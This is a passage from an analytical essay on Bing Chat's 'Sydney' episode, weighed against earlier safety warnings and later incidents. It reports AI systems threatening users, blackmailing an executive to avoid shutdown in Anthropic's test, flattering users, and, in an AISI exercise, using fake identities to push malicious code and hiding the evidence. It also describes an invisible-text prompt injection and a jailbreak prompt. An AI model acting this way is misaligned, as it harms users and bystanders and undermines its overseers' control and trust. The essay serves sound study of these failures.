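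The paper counts an untrue statement as deception only if it benefits the system, and otherwise calls it an error. It applies the same condition to manipulation. The reason is practical: developers can look for whatever in the training rewards manipulation and remove it, but errors have too many causes to eliminate them all. By this standard, most of Sydney's gaslighting was error. The paper describes the behaviour very well, but it assumes that the system gains by manipulating people, which probably wasn't true of Sydney.

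There was already some evidence that this cause could operate. In a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, which both DeepMind papers cite, two programs trained by trial and error to negotiate learned to deceive each other, although nobody had designed them to. Deception improved their results in that game, whereas nobody has identified a similar benefit from Bing Chat's rudeness.

Kenton and his co-authors also describe causes that fit Bing Chat better. They trace bad behaviour to designers' mistakes in the training data, in the training process, and in failing to foresee some situations. The long conversations that surprised Microsoft are close to a textbook case of the last. But these three categories would also cover nearly anything else that could go wrong with a trained system, so it is unremarkable that Bing Chat fits one of them.

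The paper also noted that attempts to measure manipulation by AI were at an early stage and that nobody had yet studied it in language agents. A Microsoft engineer who read the paper would have known to worry about manipulation but would not have found a ready-made test for it.

### A human-sounding voice

Some of the warnings were more about users than about chatbots. Bender and colleagues argue that people understand language by working out what the other person believes and intends. We form a rough picture of the author even when we don't know who wrote a text, and we do so just as readily when nobody wrote it. They write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Weidinger and colleagues add that people in some studies responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to software.

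Matt O'Brien, the AP reporter whom Bing Chat unsettled, is a good example. These passages predicted the public's reaction to Sydney very well.

They are much worse as a forecast of the harm. Weidinger and her co-authors feared that people would trust a human-like chatbot too much. Users might treat it as a therapist, tell it private things, or take its advice without checking. They even suggested that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one which is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. Reading this in 2022, one would have expected a chatbot that was too agreeable. In the published conversations with Sydney, few users seem to have trusted it, and it was Roose who coaxed secrets out of the chatbot. (Those conversations come from people whom it alarmed, though. Anyone who quietly took its word for something had no reason to post a screenshot.)

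One of their smaller warnings was more accurate. They said people might shift responsibility for a human-like system from its developers to the system itself. Many of the February headlines were about what the chatbot had done, and the articles mentioned Microsoft, which had built it and decided to release it, further down.

Bender and colleagues ended with a broader warning that work on imitating human behaviour is a "bright line" in AI development, because the consequences need to be understood before anyone goes ahead. They also recommended the pre-mortem, which takes little effort: a team imagines that its project has already failed and works backwards to the reasons. A Microsoft team that tried this in January 2023 might have imagined the chatbot quarrelling with a customer, particularly if someone on the team had seen Deepa Gupta's complaint.

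More recent work describes a category of harm that fits Roose's experience and that the 2021 papers lacked. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that human-like systems carry risks beyond toxicity, bias and false claims, because the pattern of a conversation can be harmful even when each reply looks fine by itself. Most of Sydney's declarations of love would have passed any test for toxic language, but the problem was that Sydney kept making them. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on whether human-like design is a mistake, and much depends on whether the design is disclosed and suits the setting.

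### Asking models whether they mind being shut down

In December 2022, seven weeks before Microsoft's launch, Ethan Perez and a large group of co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Evan Hubinger, one of the co-authors, had the paper's experiment in mind when he suggested that behaviour like Bing Chat's might be harder to remove from larger models.

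Writing test questions by hand is slow, so Perez and his colleagues had a language model write them. For many of the tests, they described a trait, such as not wanting to be shut down, and asked the model for statements that only people with the trait would agree with, and for others that such people would reject. A model then scored the statements, and the team kept those that fitted best. With this method and some more elaborate ones, they made 154 sets of questions on subjects including politics, religion, personality and the pursuit of dangerous goals. Human raters agreed with between 90% and 100% of the labels.

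The team then tested Anthropic's own models, which ranged from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 52 billion. Some had no RLHF training and others had varying amounts. The team typically showed a model a statement, something like "I would rather not be switched off", and asked whether the model would say it. Half the statements expressed the trait being tested and half expressed its opposite, so a model that guessed at random would score 50%.

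Without RLHF, the smaller models chose the answer expressing a wish to avoid shutdown very close to 50% of the time, and the two largest, with 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, chose it about 60% of the time. More RLHF training made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown, as well as stronger opinions on gun rights and immigration.

The team also measured sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. An invented user introduced himself in a way that revealed his opinions, then asked the model for its own. Larger models repeated the user's views more often. On one measure, the largest model without RLHF gave the user's presumed answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest models did so more than 90% of the time. RLHF had little effect on this.

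### Did the experiment foretell Sydney?

Gwern Branwen argued that if larger models express more self-preservation, a chatbot built on GPT-4 should express more of it than any earlier chatbot. He thought this might partly explain why Sydney retaliated against people who seemed to be hacking it.

The numbers only weakly support this. If Gwern was right that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, then only the results without RLHF apply to Bing Chat, and those are the 60% scores. Choosing the self-preserving answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, is much milder than threatening to report a student to the authorities. GPT-4 was presumably larger than anything Perez tested and might have scored higher, but nobody had the figure. The RLHF result would lead us to expect more talk of self-preservation from ChatGPT than from Bing Chat, the opposite of what happened.

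One commenter objected that the experiment had tested models only when playing an "Assistant" character, so it could not establish that large models in general want to preserve themselves. Gwern correctly answered that Sydney was an assistant character too, so the finding was general enough for this purpose.

The same paper that found more self-preservation in larger models also found more sycophancy, which is harder to square with Sydney, a chatbot famous for arguing. A reader who credits the experiment with predicting the threats can't ignore that it also predicted a chatbot eager to agree.

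Gwern replied that 75% is not an overwhelming tendency, which is fair, but he did not address the scores above 90%. He also argued that Sydney was reasonably polite and cooperative when people asked it ordinary questions, and went wrong after an argument had started or a search had turned up something provoking. He added that Microsoft had probably trained it on dialogues, which would have made it less sycophantic about opinions because people love to bicker with chatbots. He called the evidence ambiguous.

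His second reply fits the record, but a model can be polite to a customer without giving way to him. The experiment may still hold up, because in the sycophancy questions the invented user spoke first, before the model had committed itself to anything. Bing Chat had already told the *Avatar* user that the film wasn't out, so agreeing with him would have meant contradicting itself. A model might well echo a stranger's politics and also defend its own mistakes. In that case the sycophancy result is consistent with Sydney's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show what a model does after a user contradicts it, which is where most of the trouble began.

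The commenter who raised the sycophancy objection had also tried to repeat that part of the experiment on OpenAI's models. Some of the models with further training were sycophantic, but none of the base models were. On this evidence, a Bing Chat that was still close to a base model probably wouldn't flatter anyone, which supports Gwern's account of the training. The finding also weakens his use of the experiment, because Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI model. If Anthropic's result on sycophancy didn't carry over to OpenAI's models, its result on self-preservation might not either.

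Someone else suggested that companies had made their other chatbots sycophantic to stop them from acting like Sydney, but this is hard to reconcile with Perez's finding that RLHF barely changed sycophancy.

The experiment's most serious limitation is that it measured only answers to questions. People's answers on a questionnaire are a mediocre guide to how they behave in a quarrel, and in 2022 hardly anyone had checked whether language models' answers were related to their behaviour. The model that expressed a wish to stay switched on might still have been pleasant in an ordinary conversation about cinema times. The 2018 study of abusive users measured conduct, but its models were far weaker than GPT-4. Before February 2023, nobody appears to have provoked a large model over many turns and counted how often it became hostile to the user.

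### Tay, and how little theory it took

Anyone who remembered Tay could have guessed that another public chatbot might embarrass Microsoft. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, designed to talk like a 19-year-old American girl and to learn from the people who talked to it. Users began teaching it racist and sexist messages. Many of the worst tweets came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user had typed, but not all did. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

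Microsoft's other chatbots make the pattern less regular. Xiaoice, launched in China in 2014, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations by the time of Tay without a major incident. But when a researcher told Zo, Tay's replacement, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women", in an example that Dinan and colleagues reprint. So two of these three chatbots embarrassed Microsoft before Sydney, Tay far more than Zo. Three chatbots are too few to estimate a rate, and chatbots that never offend anyone are less likely to be written about. Still, these cases made another embarrassment unsurprising, so a warning that a chatbot would say something offensive deserves very little credit for coming true.

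Tay was also a poor guide to what Sydney would do. Tay mostly offended third parties with things its users had fed it, whereas Sydney offended its users. Microsoft seems to have learned the obvious lesson of Tay, to beware of malicious people, judging by the malicious user in its automated tests. Weidinger's list and Dinan's paper both treat Tay as the standard example of a chatbot producing harmful language, so Microsoft was not alone in preparing for a repeat of Tay.

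### The warnings against the four tests

All of this work appeared before February 2023, so it passes the test on date, though the Perez paper needs a small qualification because Deepa Gupta's complaint predates it by almost four weeks. If the complaint is genuine, the behaviour had begun before the publication of the experiment that supposedly predicted it.

None of these works describes a chatbot that declares love for a user and tells him to doubt his marriage. The nearest are Kenton's remarks on charm and the chatbots of 2018 that responded flirtatiously to abuse. None describes a chatbot that expresses resentment about its news coverage either. That omission is easier to excuse, since few people in 2021 had reason to imagine a chatbot that could look up what had been written about it.

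| Warning | Did it name the behaviour? | Did it name the cause? | Did it say what would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | In part: abusive text, and readers who sense a mind behind it | In part: abuse in web text | Not for hostility |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | Closely: guilt-tripping, gaslighting, threats to end the conversation | Doubtful for manipulation, which must benefit the system; better for unforeseen situations | No, the causes cover almost any failure |
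| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | In part: insults, threats and false claims, but also too much trust | Yes for the false claims, no for the anger | In part: risks marked "anticipated" might never appear |
| Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018, as cited by Dinan and colleagues | Closely: counter-aggression and flirting, but towards abusive users | Only negatively: cleaning the data was not enough | Yes, others can repeat the test |
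| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Loosely: a stated wish to avoid shutdown, along with sycophancy | Model size, possibly; RLHF, probably not | Yes, others can put the questions to other models |
| The example of Tay, 2016 | Only that there would be an embarrassment | No, it pointed to malicious users | Yes: public chatbots that cause no scandal, as Xiaoice apparently did |

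## Did better training make the behaviour go away?

The competing explanations of Bing Chat's hostility imply different behaviour in later chatbots. If Microsoft had skipped a training step, as Gwern thought, the hostility should have faded once companies trained their models more thoroughly. If such behaviour is harder to train out of larger models, which Hubinger called the scary hypothesis, it should have come back in more serious forms, because later models can do more.

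Karnofsky leaned towards the first explanation, but he warned that the tamer Bing Chat he expected might falsely reassure people. He and the optimists both predicted polite chatbots, so politeness is a poor test of who was right. A better test is how a model behaves in situations that its new training did not cover.

### Sydney's return in Copilot

Microsoft gradually raised its limit on conversations to 30 turns a session. It also rewrote the hidden rules so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and would refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Many users complained that this had made it useless. None of these changes removed the Sydney character from the model. Cristiano Giardina put a message in invisible text on a website he built called Bring Sydney Back. When Bing Chat read the page, the message overrode the hidden rules and the chatbot answered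 as Sydney.

By February 2024 Microsoft had renamed the product Copilot, and users were again posting threats from the chatbot. Windows Central reproduced one post headed "Sydney is back". Some users had found that a single message could make the chatbot act as a tyrant called SupremacyAGI. In the message, which Creative Bloq printed, the user objects to this new name and to being legally required to worship the chatbot, and asks to keep calling it Copilot. The user had made up the name, the worship and the law, so the chatbot only had to accept the premise. It typically answered that it had hacked into the global network and taken control of every device.

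Other users had done less to provoke Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, did it three more times, and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested it might be wrong, and finished with a devil emoji.

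Microsoft replied that people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems and that nobody using the service as intended would see such answers. That fairly describes the SupremacyAGI message. But Fraser denied doing anything sneaky, and a person in real distress might type his question.

The persona account plausibly explains the emoji case. Once Copilot had used an emoji by mistake, the model was continuing a text in which one speaker had just hurt another despite being begged not to. A cruel speaker fits that text fairly well, and each further emoji made it fit better.

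Copilot's threats may have come from the 2023 model rather than a better-trained one. Users could reportedly still reach the 2023 model until August 2024, through a setting called Creative Mode. If that model wrote the threats, their return after a year is weak evidence about whether extra training can remove them.

### Flattery in ChatGPT, Hitler in Grok

The next two scandals involved newer models, and their makers blamed causes that had little to do with skipped training. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which it praised terrible ideas, including one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

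In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it anyway.

More RLHF can't be a complete fix, because the result depends on what the training rewards. Sydney quarrelled with its users, possibly because Microsoft made too little use of human ratings in its training. But GPT-4o flattered its users because OpenAI gave one kind of rating too much weight. The flattering model would have looked like an improvement if judged by its thumbs-up rate, the kind of measure Microsoft cited in defence of Bing Chat.

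On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. Among other things, the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Some of those posts came from extremists. The journalist Kelsey Piper put more of the blame on training in an article titled *Elon Musk Trained Grok on X Users. It Became a Hitler Fan*.

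By xAI's account, the offensive material came from users' posts, which makes Grok's case closer to Tay's than to Sydney's. Microsoft had also said that Bing Chat reflected its users' tone, but that was a side effect, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to do it. Both companies dealt with the problem by reversing a recent change, so neither case suggests that misbehaviour gets harder to remove as models get larger. They do suggest that a company can quickly make a well-behaved model misbehave without meaning to.

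### Blackmail at an invented company

A much stronger candidate for a return of Sydney's behaviour came from an experiment. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues of how models behave as agents, with access to tools such as email.

In the best-known scene, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. While reading the company's inbox, it learns that an executive, Kyle, will shut it down at 5pm and is having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model had a business goal that conflicted with the company's plans, discouraged it from raising the threat with other staff, and counted how often it tried to use the affair against Kyle. In one such attempt, quoted by VentureBeat, the model wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

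The team tested 16 models from several companies. Most of the rates below come from *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from NDTV.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
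| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These figures come from a text-only version of the test, as The Decoder points out. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was in danger of dying and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models were willing to let him die if they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

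The same complaint applies to the blackmail experiments. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failing and doing harm, while real workplaces usually offer something in between. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from July 2025, goes further and compares such studies to the old attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. On this view, when an elaborate story encourages a model to behave badly, the result is weak evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

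The critics are right that 96% is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail someone, and that an affair and a 5pm deadline in the same short inbox strongly hint at what comes next. But nobody asked Alex to imagine being wicked, as Roose did when he asked Bing Chat about its shadow self. The models had also been through far more safety training than Bing Chat probably had. Ideally, a model with that training would accept being replaced, however strongly the story hinted at blackmail.

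Lynch and his colleagues also checked whether the models treated the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that models blackmail only because they recognise a test. It doesn't rule out role-play, since a model playing a character could also state that the situation was real.

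A later replication suggests that the scenario alone isn't enough to produce blackmail. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a version with eleven emails and no assigned goal, run on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller model, with eight billion parameters, used blackmail once in 400 runs, though it may have been too weak to recognise the opportunity. The researchers added various statements to the larger model's prompt. Only a goal of putting results above ethics raised the blackmail rate, and only when it was in the system prompt. A statement that the situation was real made no clear difference, so the 2025 finding about belief may not hold for every model.

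### How Anthropic got the rate to zero

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed the blackmail and could partly explain it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, and none of it covered a model using tools on its own. They believe that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story would do.

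One of their experiments supports this. In a related scene about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Anthropic had trained a well-behaved character called Claude, and a different name seems to have moved the model away from that character. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

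This is close to Gwern's explanation of Sydney. He thought Microsoft had skipped most of a training step, while Kutasov and colleagues think Anthropic did the step but only for one kind of situation. In both accounts, the model behaves like the text it learned from in situations the later training didn't cover.

The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these the user faced a moral problem and the assistant only gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents describing the character Anthropic wanted, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

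Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on the test and never used blackmail. Taken alone, this result would strongly support the skipped-step explanation.

But Haiku 4.5 had been trained on scenarios closely resembling the test, and so had Sonnet 4.5, released the month before. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios resembling the test. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models about equally safe. Karnofsky had worried about this kind of success. Kutasov and colleagues call training on scenarios like the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

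A different reason for caution applies to the models after those two. Anthropic published the scene in June 2025, so later models may have been trained on accounts of it and recognised it. The company also designed the test, trained the models and marked the results. It concedes that its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take some catastrophic action on its own.

### From threats to acts

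Sydney's threats went only to the user in the chat, who could close the window. An agent's output goes first to other software, which looks for commands in an agreed format, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. If the model writes a command to send an email, the software sends it.

An AI system's actions are also better evidence of its goals than the threats it prints. To get a stranger to approve a piece of code, an agent has to take many steps and adjust when some of them fail. If the adjustments keep serving the same end, the system is pursuing that end in the sense that matters for the older warnings.

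One incident from February 2026 has features of both. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain matplotlib, a free graph-drawing tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes rejecting code from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then searched through his past work and published an attack on him. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the attack accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom" out of ego and fear of competition. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

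This is the closest later parallel to Sydney's wounded pride. An AI insulted someone after an ordinary refusal, but this time it also did some research and made the attack public. Agents of this kind run on a file that describes their personality, which a person can write and the agent can sometimes edit. What the case is evidence of depends heavily on how much a human encouraged the attack, or at least the temperament behind it, and the operator came forward only after Shambaugh's first post. The Decoder judged that a human probably hadn't ordered the attack directly, but the personality file could still have included instructions to be combative.

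A better-documented case followed in July, during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten attempts, a model took actions that affected real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

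In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, apparently as an indirect way to solve the exercise. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and some later agents found and used its accounts. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI noticed only because the agent's use of an anonymity network set off a general security alarm. AISI then shut everything down within about an hour.

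From these figures, about one in five of Mythos 5's attempts (nine of 43) involved such actions, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attempts were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left, and AISI traces most of the actions to a single line of activity. In several attempts, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The mistake can't explain all of the actions, since some agents took them even with correct instructions.

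According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the agent understood that the people were real. The objection to the blackmail study therefore partly applies here too, because the agent was in an artificial exercise and may have thought the maintainer, who was a real person, was part of it.

The agent was trying to finish the task it had been given, not to avoid being shut down, and as far as AISI reports, it expressed no resentment. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. It resembles the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines to win at chess, much more than it resembles Sydney's. The agent also hid the evidence once somebody objected, which the theory of the treacherous turn would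 lead one to expect and which Bing Chat never did.

AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In this case at least, the false reassurance Karnofsky described had a practical consequence. Professional testers had relied on the good behaviour they had seen in earlier models, but it didn't hold in this situation.

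Better training made Sydney's kind of behaviour rare, at least in ordinary conversation and in the tests that companies trained for. More capable models were then used in situations that the training hadn't covered, where they did worse things than Bing Chat could have done. Both of the original expectations came partly true, and the evidence doesn't show which will matter more. A fair test of the scary hypothesis would give small and large models the same safety training and compare them in the same unfamiliar situations. The incidents since 2023 don't provide that comparison because they involve different models, training, tools and instructions.

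### Models that have read about Sydney

Later models are also difficult to use as evidence about Sydney, because people shared Bing Chat's famous conversations widely online and companies train new models on text from the internet. A later model that talks like Sydney may have developed the same fault independently, or it may be imitating a character in its training data.

Gwern argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that this had already happened. His main example was the base version of Llama 3.1, a very large model from Meta. It was recent, so its training data probably included a lot about Sydney, and it had not been trained further to hide the character. In early August 2024 a Twitter user showed that it could play Sydney and deliver a rant about Kevin Roose. Gwern expected Meta's next model to do a stronger Sydney, because it would also learn from images and much of the original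 text existed only in screenshots.

He also expected the character to be present in the best commercial models but hard to bring out. Anyone who managed it would need so much prompting that others would say the prompt had created it. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because a commercial model that never sounds like Sydney would also be consistent with it. Researchers with access to the underlying base models could check, but outsiders usually don't have that access.

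Roose encountered a milder version of the problem. In an August 2024 column, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, he wrote that chatbots from several companies seemed to treat him as a threat, presumably because their training data or web searches identified him as the reporter whose story had led Microsoft to restrict Sydney. He tried to repair his reputation, partly by hiding flattering text on his own website. The many articles linking him with Sydney's downfall can explain why a model would write a hostile paragraph about him, without supposing that it holds a grudge.

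Contamination of this sort also extends well beyond Sydney. Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web (2026) concluded that the model had learned a pattern from stories about cornered AIs, and that the test had matched the pattern. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful, and describe science fiction as the most likely source. They found that adding stories about good AIs reduced misbehaviour, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish what caused the misbehaviour.

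Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training models from scratch. The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. The team trained one on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short dilemmas with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned.

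| What the model had read | Misaligned answers, on dilemmas the invented documents covered | Misaligned answers, on other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made a clear difference, so what people write about AI seems to affect how a model plays an AI. Adding more bad examples had a much smaller effect. The model chose the misaligned answer six points more often, and only on the dilemmas that the documents had covered. Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so the extra documents moved the model from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing. After further training as an assistant, the model that had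 read the extra bad examples did better than the one that had read ordinary text, though Tice and colleagues also describe ways of adding such documents that did lasting harm.

The experiment is only weak evidence that stories about Sydney make later chatbots dangerous. The models were small and only chose between two answers. The filter also removed everything from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to technical papers on AI safety, so the effect of the Sydney material can't be isolated. But the experiment does make imitation a serious alternative explanation whenever a newer chatbot sounds like Sydney.

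Imitation of a fictional AI is harder to use as an explanation for the AISI case, where the agent may have followed human examples. In an attack discovered in 2024, somebody had used invented identities to wear down the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and get a hidden back door into it. Accounts of that attack in the training data would give a model the method, but they don't explain why an agent would use it on a stranger when its task was to solve an exercise.

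The original Bing Chat had older fiction to draw on but no stories about Sydney. Deepa Gupta's complaint and the first February screenshots are therefore uncontaminated by such stories, unlike any later evidence. To get an independent second case, someone would have to train a chatbot on text with the Sydney material removed, give it as little further training as Microsoft is supposed to have given Bing Chat, and then tell it that it has the year wrong.

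## How did different camps use the episode?

People trying to interpret Sydney in February 2023 had only a few dozen screenshots and one long transcript, because the later experiments had not yet been run. Most came away with the same conclusions they already held about AI, technology companies or journalists, and only a few reported changing their minds.

### A warning about later systems

Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, gave the best-known statement of the alarmed view when he told Time that "Sydney is a warning shot." He worried that a system with internet access was threatening its users, that nobody understood why, and that competing companies would soon build more capable ones, though he didn't think Bing Chat itself was a reason to panic. He called it "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous", meaning a danger to humanity's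 survival.

Leahy thought of language models as aliens and argued that methods like RLHF only put "a nice little mask" on them, which slips when they get an unexpected prompt. Sydney fits this argument poorly. If Microsoft skipped RLHF, there was hardly any mask to slip, and the prompts that got ChatGPT to break OpenAI's rules would be better evidence. Sydney's character wasn't very alien either. It sulked, flirted and held grudges, as many people do online. Leahy could reply that this character was just another mask, but then the screenshots don't show what was behind it.

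Zvi welcomed the alarm for a different reason. His main fear was something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would come without warning. He considered Bing Chat frightening but still "Mostly Harmless", so he hoped it could serve as "a fire alarm, a shot across the bow". He valued it mainly for its effect on people who had never worried about AI. He also reprinted the researcher John Wentworth's argument that the threats were probably not misalignment at all, and seems to have agreed with it. He feared that companies might respond to the episode with superficial precautions that would make later warnings harder to see.

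*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post from that month on the LessWrong forum, went much further. Its writer volunteered to panic in public so that more respectable people might follow. The post credited Bing Chat with "human-level intelligence" and voiced a suspicion that the chatbot's childish, emotional character was a front for a sophisticated manipulator.

One commenter tested whether Bing Chat could pass hidden messages by asking it to conceal the word "potato" in an explanation of how aeroplanes work. It wrote five sentences and claimed their first letters spelled the word backwards, but the letters were A, T, T, T and T. When the commenter asked it to list them, it included "O for The" and "P for The". This makes it hard to believe that Bing Chat was a sophisticated manipulator, although the commenter found that GPT-4 did much better on OpenAI's own site.

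In the replies, the post's author extrapolated from the jump between ChatGPT and Sydney and thought that another year might bring the world to the verge of superintelligence. That had not happened by February 2024. Another commenter had already pointed out that, although the two chatbots came out within three months of each other, the improvement between them had taken a whole generation of models. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so the short gap between the two products was a poor measure of how fast the technology was improving.

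In the same discussion, a self-described layman gave one of the clearest reports of a changed mind. They had vaguely expected dramatic changes from AI around 2050. After trying ChatGPT they expected them within the decade, and after Sydney within five years. Another commenter, who had followed language models more closely, had barely changed their view and called Bing Chat "scary in expected ways". This commenter argued that people who already expected something weird and frightening to turn up should not become more worried when it does. The layman seems to have reacted mainly to the model's abilities, so a polite chatbot with the same abilities should have changed the forecast about as much.

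### Russell's testimony to the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate AI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) used Sydney as his main example when he told the senators that language models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody had a way to find out what these were.

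Russell argued that people choose their words to achieve something, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them, and that a language model learns to imitate those choices. A model trained on several languages learns to write in one at a time, and he thought it reasonable to expect a model to pursue one goal at a time too. He called each goal a "mode" and argued that once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model tends to choose words that would achieve that goal. Russell wrote that something in Roose's conversation seemed to have activated the "marry me" goal, and Sydney kept returning to it while Roose tried to discuss garden rakes and programming languages.

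In his Senate testimony, Russell quoted Sydney's declarations of love at some length but left out everything Roose had typed before them, including his request for a secret, though a footnote urges readers to consult the transcript. The omission doesn't defeat Russell's argument, because any mode the chatbot enters has to start at some point in the conversation, but it makes the declarations seem much more mysterious than they were.

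The word "objectives" raises a larger problem. Russell's modes depend on the conversation and can contradict each other. He suggested that a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. This is close to janus's view that a model can play characters with opposite goals. But janus concluded that the model itself probably wants nothing, while Russell concluded that models might pursue humanlike goals on their own behalf. Sydney's behaviour fits their shared idea that a model's goals can vary with the conversation, since its goal survived a change of subject but not the end of a session. A model whose goal ends with the session can still do harm, for instance by manipulating the user, but it can't carry out the patient planning that Bostrom described. Russell told the senators that these models had no lasting memory and had difficulty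 making complex plans.

Russell had worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. His usual worry was that a machine would pursue a badly specified objective too literally, as the gods did with King Midas's wish. He considered language models worse, because nobody had specified their objectives at all. He added this argument to his older view, but he didn't get it from Sydney. He made the same argument aloud, without mentioning the chatbot, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He put it a little more strongly there, saying that models "probably absorb all-too-human goals".

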